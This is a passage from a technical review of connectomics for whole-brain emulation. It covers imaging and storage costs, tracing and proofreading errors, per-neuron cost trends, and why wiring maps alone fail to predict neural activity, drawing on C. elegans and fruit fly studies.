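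SYNAPSE, a consortium of roughly ten synchrotrons, already images a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in under three years. But its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, too coarse to show synapses, and it has no plans for finer imaging. One proposal is to expand the tissue before X-raying it, which would make the synapses large enough to resolve.

| Method | Best detail | Speed | Molecular information | Largest sample at that detail |
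|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission electron microscopy | 4 × 4 × 40 nm voxels | Up to 300 million pixels a second | Very little | About 1 mm³ |
| Multi-beam scanning electron microscopy | 4 × 4 × 33 nm voxels | 100–200 million pixels a second | Very little | About 1 mm³ |
| Ion-beam milling | 10 nm or finer in all directions | Slower, with a single beam | Very little | Blocks hundreds of micrometres deep |
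| Expansion with light microscopy | About 20 nm across, 50 nm deep | 17 million voxels a second | Chosen proteins, in the same scan | About 0.001 mm³ |
| X-ray imaging | 38 nm in all directions | No large run yet | Very little | 0.0000005 mm³ |

### How much data a brain would produce

A voxel 10 nanometres on each side has a volume of 10⁻²⁴ cubic metres, so a human brain of 1.2 to 1.4 litres contains 1.2 to 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels. At two bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes, or a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes because they include brains as small as one litre. The world's digital storage totalled about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so the images of one brain would fill about a sixth of it.

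The same calculation for a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres gives an exabyte, a thousandth of a zettabyte. In *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) expect imaging the mouse hippocampus to produce about 20 petabytes. If that covers the ten cubic millimetres in the grant, a whole brain fifty times larger would also produce an exabyte.

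Compression makes these amounts manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2024 method that shrinks electron microscope images 128-fold without harming the automatic tracing that follows. The table's figures for both brains include this compression and use a storage price of $11 per terabyte, about what hard disks cost in 2023.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels at 10 nm | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2–1.4 × 10²¹ |
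| Raw images | 1 exabyte | 2.4–2.8 zettabytes |
| Disk cost, raw | $11 million | $26–31 billion |
| After 128-fold compression | 7.8 petabytes | 19–22 exabytes |
| Disk cost, compressed | About $86,000 | $206–241 million |

Voxel size affects storage almost as much as compression does. Collins and colleagues assume 18-nanometre voxels at one byte each, which gives about 206 exabytes uncompressed for a human brain, roughly a twelfth of the total above. Colour imaging increases the total, because each molecular label imaged separately adds another full set of images.

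Yang and colleagues compressed images by up to 1,024-fold. On a standard scale where 1 means identical to the original, human images scored 0.98 after 16-fold compression, 0.86 after 128-fold and 0.46 after 1,024-fold. The accuracy of software that finds synapses fell only from 94.1% to 93.9% at 512-fold. The outlines of cells within single images also barely changed up to 256-fold. However, the comparison used another program's outlines as the correct answer, and following an axon through thousands of images is a harder test. The compression program also redrew some faint or broken membranes, which reduced tracing errors in places, but it could also draw membranes that were never there.

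Existing technology could move the data. A year-long scan of a human brain would produce about 600 terabits a second, or 5 after compression. Detectors at the particle physics laboratory CERN generate about 8,000 terabits a second and filter them down to 400.

### What imaging would cost

The most widely cited budget for mapping a whole mouse brain by electron microscopy comes from a 2023 report for the charity Wellcome. Schons summarises its imaging estimate as 20 microscopes running in parallel for about five years, at $200 million to $300 million. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly estimate that twenty 91-beam microscopes would need about four years, or eight at the slow end of their usual speed range. Imaging is the cheaper part of the project. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation that adapted the Wellcome budget, adds $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them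 automatically, and correcting the traces by hand would cost billions more. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommends planning for a mouse connectome in 10 to 15 years.

A human brain has 2,400 to 2,800 times the volume of a mouse's. If imaging costs rise in proportion to volume, imaging a human brain would cost between $480 billion and $840 billion. The work would take 20 microscopes 12,000 to 14,000 years, and finishing it in five years would require 48,000 to 56,000 microscopes.

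This scaling assumes that machines get no faster or cheaper, even if someone buys fifty thousand, which makes the estimate too high, probably by a lot. It also assumes that human tissue needs the same voxel size as mouse tissue and is no harder to prepare. That may make the estimate too low, since technicians can stain a mouse brain whole but would have to process a human brain in pieces and match up the cut edges afterwards. Schons uses a simpler multiplier of 1,000 and arrives at about $100 billion for a first human connectome. That multiplier is close to the ratio of human to mouse neurons, but a microscope's workload depends on volume.

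Faster methods change the result far more than these adjustments do. Collins and colleagues calculated how long $100 million of microscopes would take to image a brain. With 200 of the nine-tile electron microscopes, a mouse brain would take 0.69 years and a human brain 1,667 years. They appear to have assumed that the machines never stop. At the 65% running time behind the 37-day estimate, the mouse brain would take about a year. With 333 light-sheet microscopes and 4.5-fold expansion, the mouse brain would take five days and the human brain 34 years. At the same rate, about 2,300 light-sheet microscopes could image a human brain in five years. They would cost roughly $700 million to buy, not counting other expenses. Nobody has yet traced a connectome from tissue expanded and imaged this way, and the several-hundredfold saving depends on the gels expanding evenly and on someone finding a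 clean way to cut them.

### Why dead tissue can wait

Slow imaging makes scanning a whole brain expensive but not impossible, because fixed tissue holds still. Collins and colleagues calculate that one 61-beam microscope would need about a million years to image a human brain. A million such microscopes would collect the same data in one year. Different laboratories could each image a block, in any order, and a project that ran out of money could resume later if the tissue stayed in good condition. Faults and radiation damage can ruin part of a sample, but they do not set a minimum imaging speed.

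Recording a living brain has a minimum speed, because a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second and an instrument that is looking elsewhere at that moment misses it. Capturing the activity of a whole human brain at 200 samples a second would mean sampling all 86 billion neurons together, or about 17 trillion measurements every second. The best optical recordings sample about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second, and only near the surface, because brain tissue scatters light. Researchers cannot divide the work by cutting the brain into blocks, since the activity would stop. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect that emulating a mammal's brain will require predicting much of its activity from its structure and molecules.

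## Tracing the wiring from the images

In a finished scan, each nerve fibre appears as a small outline in every slice it passes through. To build a connectome, software has to line up the slices, work out which outlines belong to the same cell, and find the synapses. People then correct the software's mistakes, which is called proofreading. Proofreading takes up most of the budget in the leading plan for mapping a mouse brain, and proofreading a human brain by hand would be impossible.

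### From slices to cells

Neighbouring slices never line up exactly, because cutting squeezes the tissue and the images drift from one slice to the next. Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, first roughly aligned the slices of their cubic millimetre of human cortex. Software then compared small patches of each slice with the slice before it, measured how far each patch had shifted, and warped the slice to cancel the shifts. Misalignment is still a leading cause of tracing errors, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, although the best recent software leaves only 0.06% of image pairs misaligned. At that rate, an axon one millimetre long, which crosses about 25,000 slices, would still cross about 15 misaligned pairs.

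The next step is segmentation, in which software divides the volume into separate cells. Shapson-Coe and colleagues used a flood-filling network, a neural network that starts from one point inside a cell and spreads outward until it reaches the membrane, then repeats this from other points until it has filled the whole volume. This produces fragments of cells. Where two fragments touch, the software runs the network once from each side and joins them if the two runs agree.

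Only 13 of the 365,404 fragments that made up the hand-checked neurons mixed parts of two cells. Most of the errors came from joining the fragments. A looser setting for joining them left an average of 238 breaks and 400 false joins for people to correct in each cell, while a stricter one left 504 breaks and 257 false joins. The team used the stricter version for its analyses.

A separate program finds the synapses by recognising the structures on either side of the junction, and predicts whether each one excites or inhibits the next cell. It found about 150 million in the human sample. People checked a selection of axons and found that the program had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. About 3% of its detections were false, and it had mislabelled the type of 13% to 15% of synapses. The raw list contains 38.6 million inhibitory synapses, but the team estimates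 the true number at 50.3 million. A model built directly from that list would have too little inhibition, even if every fibre were traced perfectly.

### How one mistake spreads

Breaks and false joins are usually called split errors and merge errors, the terms used in *ConnectomeBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can proofread the tracing. The software has many chances to make one along a long axon. If it follows a fibre correctly from one slice to the next with probability p, it gets through n slices without a mistake with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.9999 and 25,000 slices, that is 8%. Raising p to 0.99999 increases the chance to 78%, but for an axon one centimetre long, which crosses ten times as many slices, it drops back to 8%. Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

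The damage from an error depends on where it falls, so the number of errors is a poor measure of how wrong a map is. Suppose neuron A's axon makes 10,000 synapses, which is within the normal range for a mammal, and the software loses the axon halfway along, where one slice has a fold. The 5,000 synapses beyond the fold are left on an unidentified fragment. If the software then attaches the fragment to a passing axon from neuron B, the map lacks 5,000 real connections and contains 5,000 false ones. If A excites its targets and B inhibits its own, the map also records those excitatory synapses as inhibitory. The same mistake near the tip of a branch might affect ten synapses.

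Axons are harder to trace than dendrites because they are thinner. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, which draws on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, reports that the dendrites traced by software were generally complete but often had pieces of other cells attached. The axons needed both cleaning and extending. The researchers fully corrected the axons of only 84 neurons. For another 64, they extended only the branches relevant to their question.

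### Correcting the map by hand

Proofreaders work with the images and a three-dimensional model of each cell side by side, cutting apart falsely merged cells and attaching loose fragments to the neurons they came from. Checking everything is impossible even in a fly, according to *Autoproof* (2025), so they start with the corrections that recover the most synapses. In a workflow called focused proofreading, the software lists pairs of segments that it scored just below its threshold for joining, and a person accepts or rejects each pair.

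A program can be trained on past proofreading decisions to make new ones. *Autoproof* reports one trained on the proofreading of the male fly described below. It would have delivered 90% of the value of focused proofreading at a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments, a job that would have taken a person about four years.

A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, according to Schons. Proofreading just the nearby axon branches of a mouse pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex, takes about 40 hours. Reviewers spent about 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, but a whole human neuron would take far longer, because the sample is a slab 170 micrometres thick and most axons leave it after a short distance.

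### The maps so far

Complete, proofread connectomes still exist only for small animals, such as worms and fruit flies.

| Map | Published | Size | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | Complete, traced by hand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | About 3,000 neurons | Complete |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons, over 50 million synapses | All identified neurons |
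| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | 166,700 neurons, about 125 million connections | All identified neurons |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | Preliminary data only | At least 70,000 neurons | Under way |
| Mouse cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 neurons, 150 million synapses | 104 neurons at release |

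Researchers at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge made the worm map by combining images of eight animals and tracing every branch by hand. A map of an adult fly's brain followed nearly 40 years later. FlyWire, a consortium of scientists and experienced proofreaders, began correcting an automatic segmentation of a female fly's brain in 2019 and published the result in October 2024.

Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, then mapped a male fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. The final version of the paper appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. The MRC LMB in Cambridge, in its announcement *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, said the map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes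 per neuron.

A fully proofread map still leaves many connections incomplete. Software detected 312 million synapses, the connections between neurons, in the male fly, but Berg and colleagues found both ends on proofread neurons for only 40.1% of them, or about 125 million. Proofread neurons account for 94% of the sending ends but only 42% of the receiving ends, and the rest sit on small fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. A model built on the map would therefore lack three-fifths of the detected synapses. It should keep most strongly connected pairs of neurons, because connected pairs in the map share about five synapses on average, but it may lose pairs joined by only one or two. In addition, 18% of the synapses that the software reported were false, and it missed 19% of the real ones.

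Fly researchers can check a new map against older ones. In the male fly, 97.5% of neurons match a cell type in an earlier map, so a strangely shaped neuron stands out as a possible error. This check would help much less with human uploads, because human brains vary more and an upload would depend on the details that differ between brains.

The larval zebrafish will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete wiring map. Januszewski and Jain (2026) write in *A connectomics milestone* that a fully proofread version is upcoming and that their team at Google has released preliminary data on the wiring and activity of a single fish. Schons puts the cost of that work at more than $10 million since 2019.

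*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a volume of mouse brain containing more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if several slices in a row were at risk. Even so, problems with cutting and imaging left the volume in two parts. Proofreaders have fully corrected fewer than 2% of its neurons.

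In the human sample, a neuron with thousands of weak inputs occasionally had one very strong input from an axon that formed as many as 50 synapses with it. A single split error could detach such an input, or a single merge error could create a false one.

Zanichelli and colleagues give two figures for this sample's share of the human brain, 0.00007% and 0.000001%. The sample is 1.05 cubic millimetres and a human brain is 1.2 to 1.4 million, so the share is 0.00007% to 0.00009%. The smaller figure is about 80 times too low.

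### What a neuron costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm connectome cost about $5 million in 2025 dollars, or $16,500 per neuron. They put recent zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron, and Schons gives the same price for fruit flies. These prices cover the whole process, from preparing the tissue to correcting the traces. By these estimates, the cost per neuron has halved about every five years.

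The trend comes from small animals, and mammals cost much more. Forty hours of proofreading one mouse pyramidal cell costs $400 at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders charge. Customers of a reconstruction service might pay $500 to $1,000.

According to Schons, Wellcome's 2023 report estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. That is $100 to $300 for each of its 70 million neurons. Pyramidal cells cost more than this average because they are among the hardest to trace. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same report for a cost of "upwards of $1 billion", which is consistent with Schons's figures but much less precise.

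### Better tracing software

In 2025, Google researchers released PATHFINDER, software that joins fragments into neurons. It generates many possible ways to assemble the fragments, then scores the resulting shapes with a model trained on thousands of neurons that people had verified. The model learned how real neurons branch and curve, so the software can reject a join that would produce an implausible cell. On all the axons in a sample of mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method.

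The researchers estimate that PATHFINDER makes proofreading up to 84 times faster. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which implies about 800 for older methods. At the older speed, proofreading a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 625 million hours, which Wellcome's budget would cover at $11 to $34 an hour. At PATHFINDER's speed it would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years. At the same hourly rates, it would cost between $83 million and $250 million, or $1.20 to $3.60 per neuron. It would still take about 85 times as much work as the male fly did.

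These savings assume that the test results hold across a whole brain. The test used unusually clean images of a small sample, and missing slices cause many of the errors people have to fix. A system that rejects implausible shapes might also reject an unusual neuron that is real. In another recent set of images, from mouse hippocampus, proofreading was about five times more efficient than before, which would cut the cost of a $400 axon to $80.

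Januszewski and Jain, who work on PATHFINDER, report that training it on artificial neurons as well as real ones has since made it faster and more accurate. They acknowledge that verifying and annotating a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

### Protein barcodes

Barcoding gives each neuron a label that doesn't depend on its shape. Viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of them, which spreads throughout the cell. Technicians then expand the tissue and stain for a few proteins at a time over several rounds of imaging. If two fragments on either side of a missing slice carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same neuron.

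An early version, Brainbow, gave neurons about 100 distinguishable colours in 2007. E11 Bio (2025) compares its system, PRISM, to having 100,000 colours and reports that it makes tracing more accurate and bridges gaps in the tissue. The team tested it on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus.

Neurons will sometimes share a barcode by chance. With 25 proteins, each present or absent, there are 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million, so each would occur about 2,400 times among the 80 billion neurons in a human brain. Matching cells cause little trouble if they are far apart, but two connected neurons with the same barcode would be hard to tell apart. If a neuron has 4,000 partners, the chance that at least one shares its barcode is about 4,000 in 34 million, or 0.012%. That comes to roughly 10 million neurons in the whole brain, close to Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate.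 They consider this rate better than current tracing from electron microscope images, and the cells' positions would help resolve some of the ambiguous cases.

The calculation assumes that every neuron carries a full, readable barcode. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream. The proteins also spread unevenly within a cell, so the far end of an axon can appear to have a different barcode from the cell body.

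Neurons must make the proteins while they are alive, so nobody could barcode a brain that is already fixed and in storage. A patient who wanted a barcoded brain would need gene delivery to nearly all of it well before death, in addition to the planned death that good preservation already requires.

E11 Bio expects its system to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least 100-fold, by removing most of the proofreading and making imaging and segmentation cheaper. Nobody has yet mapped a whole brain this way. Schons thinks barcodes, PATHFINDER and expansion microscopy could make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

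### The bill for a human brain

Schons calculates that the price per neuron, including imaging, would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse connectome to cost $1 billion, and to about $0.01 for a human one. The table shows the total cost at several prices per neuron, assuming 70 million neurons in a mouse brain and 86 billion in a human brain.

| Price per neuron | Mouse | Human | Where the price comes from |
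|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion | Proofreading a rodent neuron by hand |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion | Recent fly and zebrafish maps, all costs |
| $10 | $700 million | $860 billion | Schons's target for the mouse |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion | Just below the lowest PATHFINDER estimate |
| $0.01 | $700,000 | $860 million | Schons's target for the human |

The cost of tracing a neuron varies widely around the average. Most neurons in the human cerebellum are tiny and have few inputs. The 16 billion neurons in the cortex would need the most work, and at $1,000 each, tracing them would cost $16 trillion.

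Proofreading time depends on the volume of tissue as well as the number of cells. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human brain would take 18 to 21 billion hours, or 9 to 10 million person-years, compared with about 800 million person-years using older methods. At $10 an hour, proofreading with PATHFINDER would cost $180 billion to $210 billion, a little over $2 per neuron.

Schons's estimate of $100 billion for a first human connectome assumes that proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, which would require software far better than PATHFINDER was in 2025. Even if proofreading were free, the total would not fall to $0.01 per neuron, because imaging alone would cost about $6 to $10 per neuron at today's prices.

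## What the wiring diagram does not show

A finished connectome shows which neurons connect and where. To run it as a program, a modeller also needs to know what each connection does when a signal arrives, and how that changes with experience. In *Connectomes*, a review centred on the fruit fly, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) warn that synapse counts do not translate directly into how strongly neurons influence each other, and that a wiring diagram cannot specify how excitable each cell is or which chemicals are acting on it. Molecular labels could recover some of this information from preserved tissue, but the rest exists only while the brain is alive.

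### What a scan could recover

| Missing detail | In electron microscope images | With molecular labels | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection strength | Number and size of synapses | Receptors at each synapse | How strongly the living synapse worked |
| Sign (exciting or inhibiting) | A clue from synapse shape in mammals | The chemical released and its receptor | The net effect when a neuron sends both kinds of signal |
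| Receptor and ion-channel types | Almost nothing | Position and amount of each labelled protein | How each type behaves, unless someone has measured it |
| Neuromodulators | Some of the packets that hold them | Which cells make them and which can respond | How much was present at a given moment |
| Electrical junctions | Some of them | Most of them, in principle | How much current each one passes |
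| Glial cells | Shape and position | Type, and some signs of their state | How they were acting on nearby synapses |
| Plasticity rules | The result at the moment of death | The proteins that take part | How much a given experience changes a connection |

Labels work well when one protein determines whether a signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, the neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine onto a sensory neuron called OLL. Acetylcholine excites many cells, but OLL has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride, so the signal should inhibit it. Staining for that receptor would be enough to predict the inhibition, which *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) confirmed in living worms. Labels can also mislead. The worm neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but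 it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide (a small protein-like molecule) with the opposite effect.

A label also shows only that a protein is present. Modellers have electrical recordings for only a small fraction of the worm's ion channels, so they use values from related channels in other animals for the rest, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, already appear in the images, and mappers could include them. Astrocytes, one kind of glial cell, adjust how synapses transmit and change, but their shape reveals little about what they were doing. Plasticity is the hardest feature to recover because a scan captures one moment. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that worms can learn during a one-minute trial, so even a map of working connections in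 living animals misses some of these changes if it averages over many trials.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

*C. elegans* is the best available test of how much these gaps matter. Researchers published its wiring in 1986 and have since mapped about ten more individuals. The worm finds food by smell, moves toward its preferred temperature, learns which cues signal food or harm, and has states resembling sleep. No model reproduces all of this, although the animal has only about 300 neurons.

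Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They bred worms in which every neuron carried a protein system that activates the cell under purple light and an indicator that glows when calcium enters the cell, a sign of activity. Coloured markers identified each neuron. The team immobilised 113 worms and used a laser to stimulate one neuron every 30 seconds, for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, while filming the rest for up to 40 minutes. Together, the recordings covered 186 of the head's 188 neurons and 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of those possible.

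Only 1,310 neuron pairs, about 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response. The true number is probably higher, because many other pairs gave results too variable to classify. The neurons that responded were on average 2.1 steps from the stimulated neuron on the wiring diagram. A large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no functional link.

The team then tested whether the wiring could have predicted these responses. They built a simulation that took its connection strengths from the worm's synapse counts and the signs from gene activity, and stimulated its neurons one by one as they had done in the animals. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but across all pairs the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair (an R² below zero, where 1 is a perfect match). The team then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements,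 still allowing only connections on the map, and the match improved but remained poor. If their simplified model is fair, recovering every strength and sign from a scan would still not be enough to predict the responses well.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate outside synapses. They release peptides and other chemicals that drift through the tissue to any cell with a matching receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms in which this kind of release is impaired, and the mutants' responses matched the wiring better, though still badly. In normal worms, a neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron that, according to the wiring, should not have responded. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way. Such signals can act in under a second.

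Molecular labels could help identify these hidden routes, since all three neuron types that responded to RID make receptors for its peptides. But the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors, and biologists have matched 461 combinations so far. These are the signals that could occur, and finding out which ones do, and when, takes experiments on living animals. *Every route counts, but some count more* (Valverde-Albacete, 2026) therefore treats the worm's working connections as a changing mix of five networks: electrical, synaptic, monoamine (chemicals such as dopamine), neuropeptide and hormonal.

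The experiment has limits that may exaggerate the mismatch. The animals were immobile, and the genetic additions made them sluggish even when free to move, at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. The simulation relied on assumed timings and response curves. The worm may also be an unusually difficult case, because peptides can easily drift across its millimetre-long body. Randi and colleagues suggest that peptides may act more slowly or weakly in larger brains.

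Wiring explains some of the worm's activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites brain-wide recordings in which highly connected "hub" neurons largely accounted for which cells were active together, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted that pattern. The paper still describes the exact relation between the worm's structure, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

The map also varies more between individuals than biologists assumed. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, even though mostly the same neurons touch one another in both. Nobody knows how much these differences affect behaviour.

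### Worm models with bodies

Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have been building a digital worm since 2011. Its simulated nervous system drives simulated muscles and can produce basic crawling. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, signals ran only from the nervous system to the body, so the worm's movements did not affect what its neurons sensed.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes that loop. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. The digital worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. *The embodied brain*, a 2026 review, describes the model as a notable combination of realistic wiring and anatomy. Deleting either the synapses or the electrical junctions impaired the digital worm's forward movement.

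However, much of the agreement comes from fitting. Zhao and colleagues could check only five representative neurons against electrical recordings, and they assigned values to the others by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the model's pattern of correlated activity matched recordings from real worms, without requiring each synapse to use the correct neurotransmitter. The result shows that some set of values can produce both the activity and the zigzag, but other sets might too.

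*Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes modWorm, a model that includes the worm's complete connectome and lets researchers replace parts such as the muscle equations. modWorm reproduces forward and backward crawling in response to stimulation or touch. As of September 2025, no worm simulation accounted for neuropeptides, signals that Randi and colleagues had found can act in under a second.

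Success at a task does not show that a map is right. Nichele (2026), in *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework*, used worm connectomes as fixed networks, trained only a small output stage, and tested them on standard computing tasks. Random networks of the same size often did better, so a network with no biological basis can score well. Worms do not face these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about whether the wiring suits the worm.

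### Why recordings cannot fill the gap

If the values are missing from the scan, researchers could try to get them by recording from the living brain. But no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, which is the threshold for a whole-brain model.

| Animal | Neurons | Best simultaneous recording |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About 300 in the whole body | About 150 in the head, or 50% |
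| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 in the brain | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | About 70 million in the brain | About 1 million near the surface, or 1.4% |

Randi and colleagues reached 99% of head neurons, but this does not count here because they combined data from many animals and left out neurons in the rest of the body.

These recordings also miss much of what happens in the cells they cover. Most rely on calcium, which rises and falls more slowly than the electrical signals that cause it, and typically take 1 to 30 samples a second. The worm recordings in the table ran at 1.7 samples a second for 16 minutes per animal. Electrodes can record every spike but reach at most a few thousand cells. Newer indicators that respond directly to voltage can follow tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish for short periods. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemicals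 that modulate neural activity.

Even perfect recordings of every neuron might not settle the values. Suppose neuron C's activity is a weighted sum of the activity of two others:

C = aA + bB.

Suppose neurons A and B connect to neuron C with weights a and b. If A and B are always equally active, and C then matches them, the recordings show only that a + b = 1. The weights could be 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2, which would make B strongly inhibitory, and all three pairs fit the data perfectly. To tell them apart, someone has to stimulate A alone and see whether C responds at the same level, half the level or three times the level. A brain with n neurons has up to n² such weights, and any change to them that cancels out in every recorded pattern leaves the fit just as good.

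Most worm neurons come in left and right pairs with similar wiring and correlated activity, so it can be hard to tell from recordings how much each neuron in a pair, A or B, influences a third neuron, C. A connectome can remove some of this ambiguity. If it shows that B has no connection to C, then B has no direct influence on C. But if both A and B connect to C, the connectome does not show how much each one contributes.

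*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* studies this problem with pairs of artificial networks. A "student" network has the same wiring as a "teacher" but unknown cell and synapse properties, and it learns to reproduce the teacher's activity. Wiring alone was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and the theory can be used to choose the most useful neurons to record. That is encouraging for mammals, because researchers can record only a sample of their neurons. But the teacher and student followed the same kind of equations, whereas a real brain may contain processes that the model leaves out, as the peptide signals in the worm show.

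Predicting how a brain responds to stimulation is a harder test of a model than predicting its activity without intervention. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, by Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues, compares standard artificial networks with networks that obey biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted what happens when researchers use light to switch neurons on or off.

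Training on passive recordings alone also takes a lot of data. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the next moment of activity. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Extending them to around two minutes would take roughly 30 times as much data, or about 8,400 worms, and the models would still leave out the worm's senses and behaviour.

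### Learning the rule in small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around the recording limit. Researchers would first record and stimulate as many neurons as possible in a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly. They would then preserve and scan the same animal, with molecular labels, and train a model to predict each neuron's behavior from its structure and molecules. Once the model worked in animals where they could check its predictions, they would apply it to a mammal's connectome, along with whatever sparse recordings they had.

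There are already concrete proposals for parts of this plan. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues suggested measuring how every worm neuron turns its inputs into outputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of stimulation experiments. For the fly, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, proposed using the connectome to identify the paths by which neurons can influence one another, then measuring the strength of each influence experimentally. They call the resulting causal map an effectome.

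The strongest evidence that function can follow from structure comes from the fly's eye. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a model with the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits and trained it to track movement in videos, without using any recordings of neurons. Its predictions of how single neurons respond agreed with measurements from living flies across dozens of experiments. The model left out neuromodulation and electrical synapses. It probably benefited from the eye's structure, which repeats the same few types of cell in column after column, so one set of values can be used for thousands of neurons.

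Some of the same group are now applying the approach to movement, according to *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on a November 2026 neuroscience conference. They linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When they prompted the fly to turn as it walked, activity in a group of steering neurons resembled that in real flies.

The plan's weakest assumption is that a rule learned from one nervous system will work in another. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested a similar assumption within a single species. Researchers often argue that a circuit's wiring matters by showing that a model with the real wiring outperforms one with shuffled wiring. Liu showed that which model performs better can depend on properties nobody has measured.

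One of Liu's models covered the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns which smells lead to reward or punishment. The model used real synapse counts for more than 6,000 neurons and had to learn 60 odours in a row. Seven properties were unknown, so Liu tried 200 combinations of values. The real wiring beat a shuffled version by 9 percentage points, both when Liu chose values that suited the real wiring and when each version got its own best values. When Liu allowed only values consistent with measurements from living flies, the real wiring did 9 points worse than the shuffled version.

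The outcome depended mainly on the share of active cells that belonged to one subtype. The real wiring had the advantage when that share was below about 18%, but recordings from living flies suggest it is about 44%. At 44%, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. If someone had tuned the model until it learned, it would still have had the biology wrong.

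Other conclusions held up. Separate dopamine pathways for reward and punishment improved learning in most plausible settings, and shuffling them never helped. Another fly circuit, which tracks the direction the animal is facing, needed its real layout in every comparison. Wiring therefore determines some functions reliably, but a modeller would need measurements to identify them.

Liu also took the model that Lappalainen and colleagues had built and gave a mirror-image version of its wiring the values that training had produced for the real wiring. The mirror image could do the task almost as well with values of its own, but with the real wiring's values it scored worse than a scrambled network in all 50 trained copies of the model. Even with the real wiring, training produced different solutions. Two groups among the 50 copies did the task almost equally well (errors of 5.297 and 5.316),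 but one type of neuron preferred a different direction of movement in each group.

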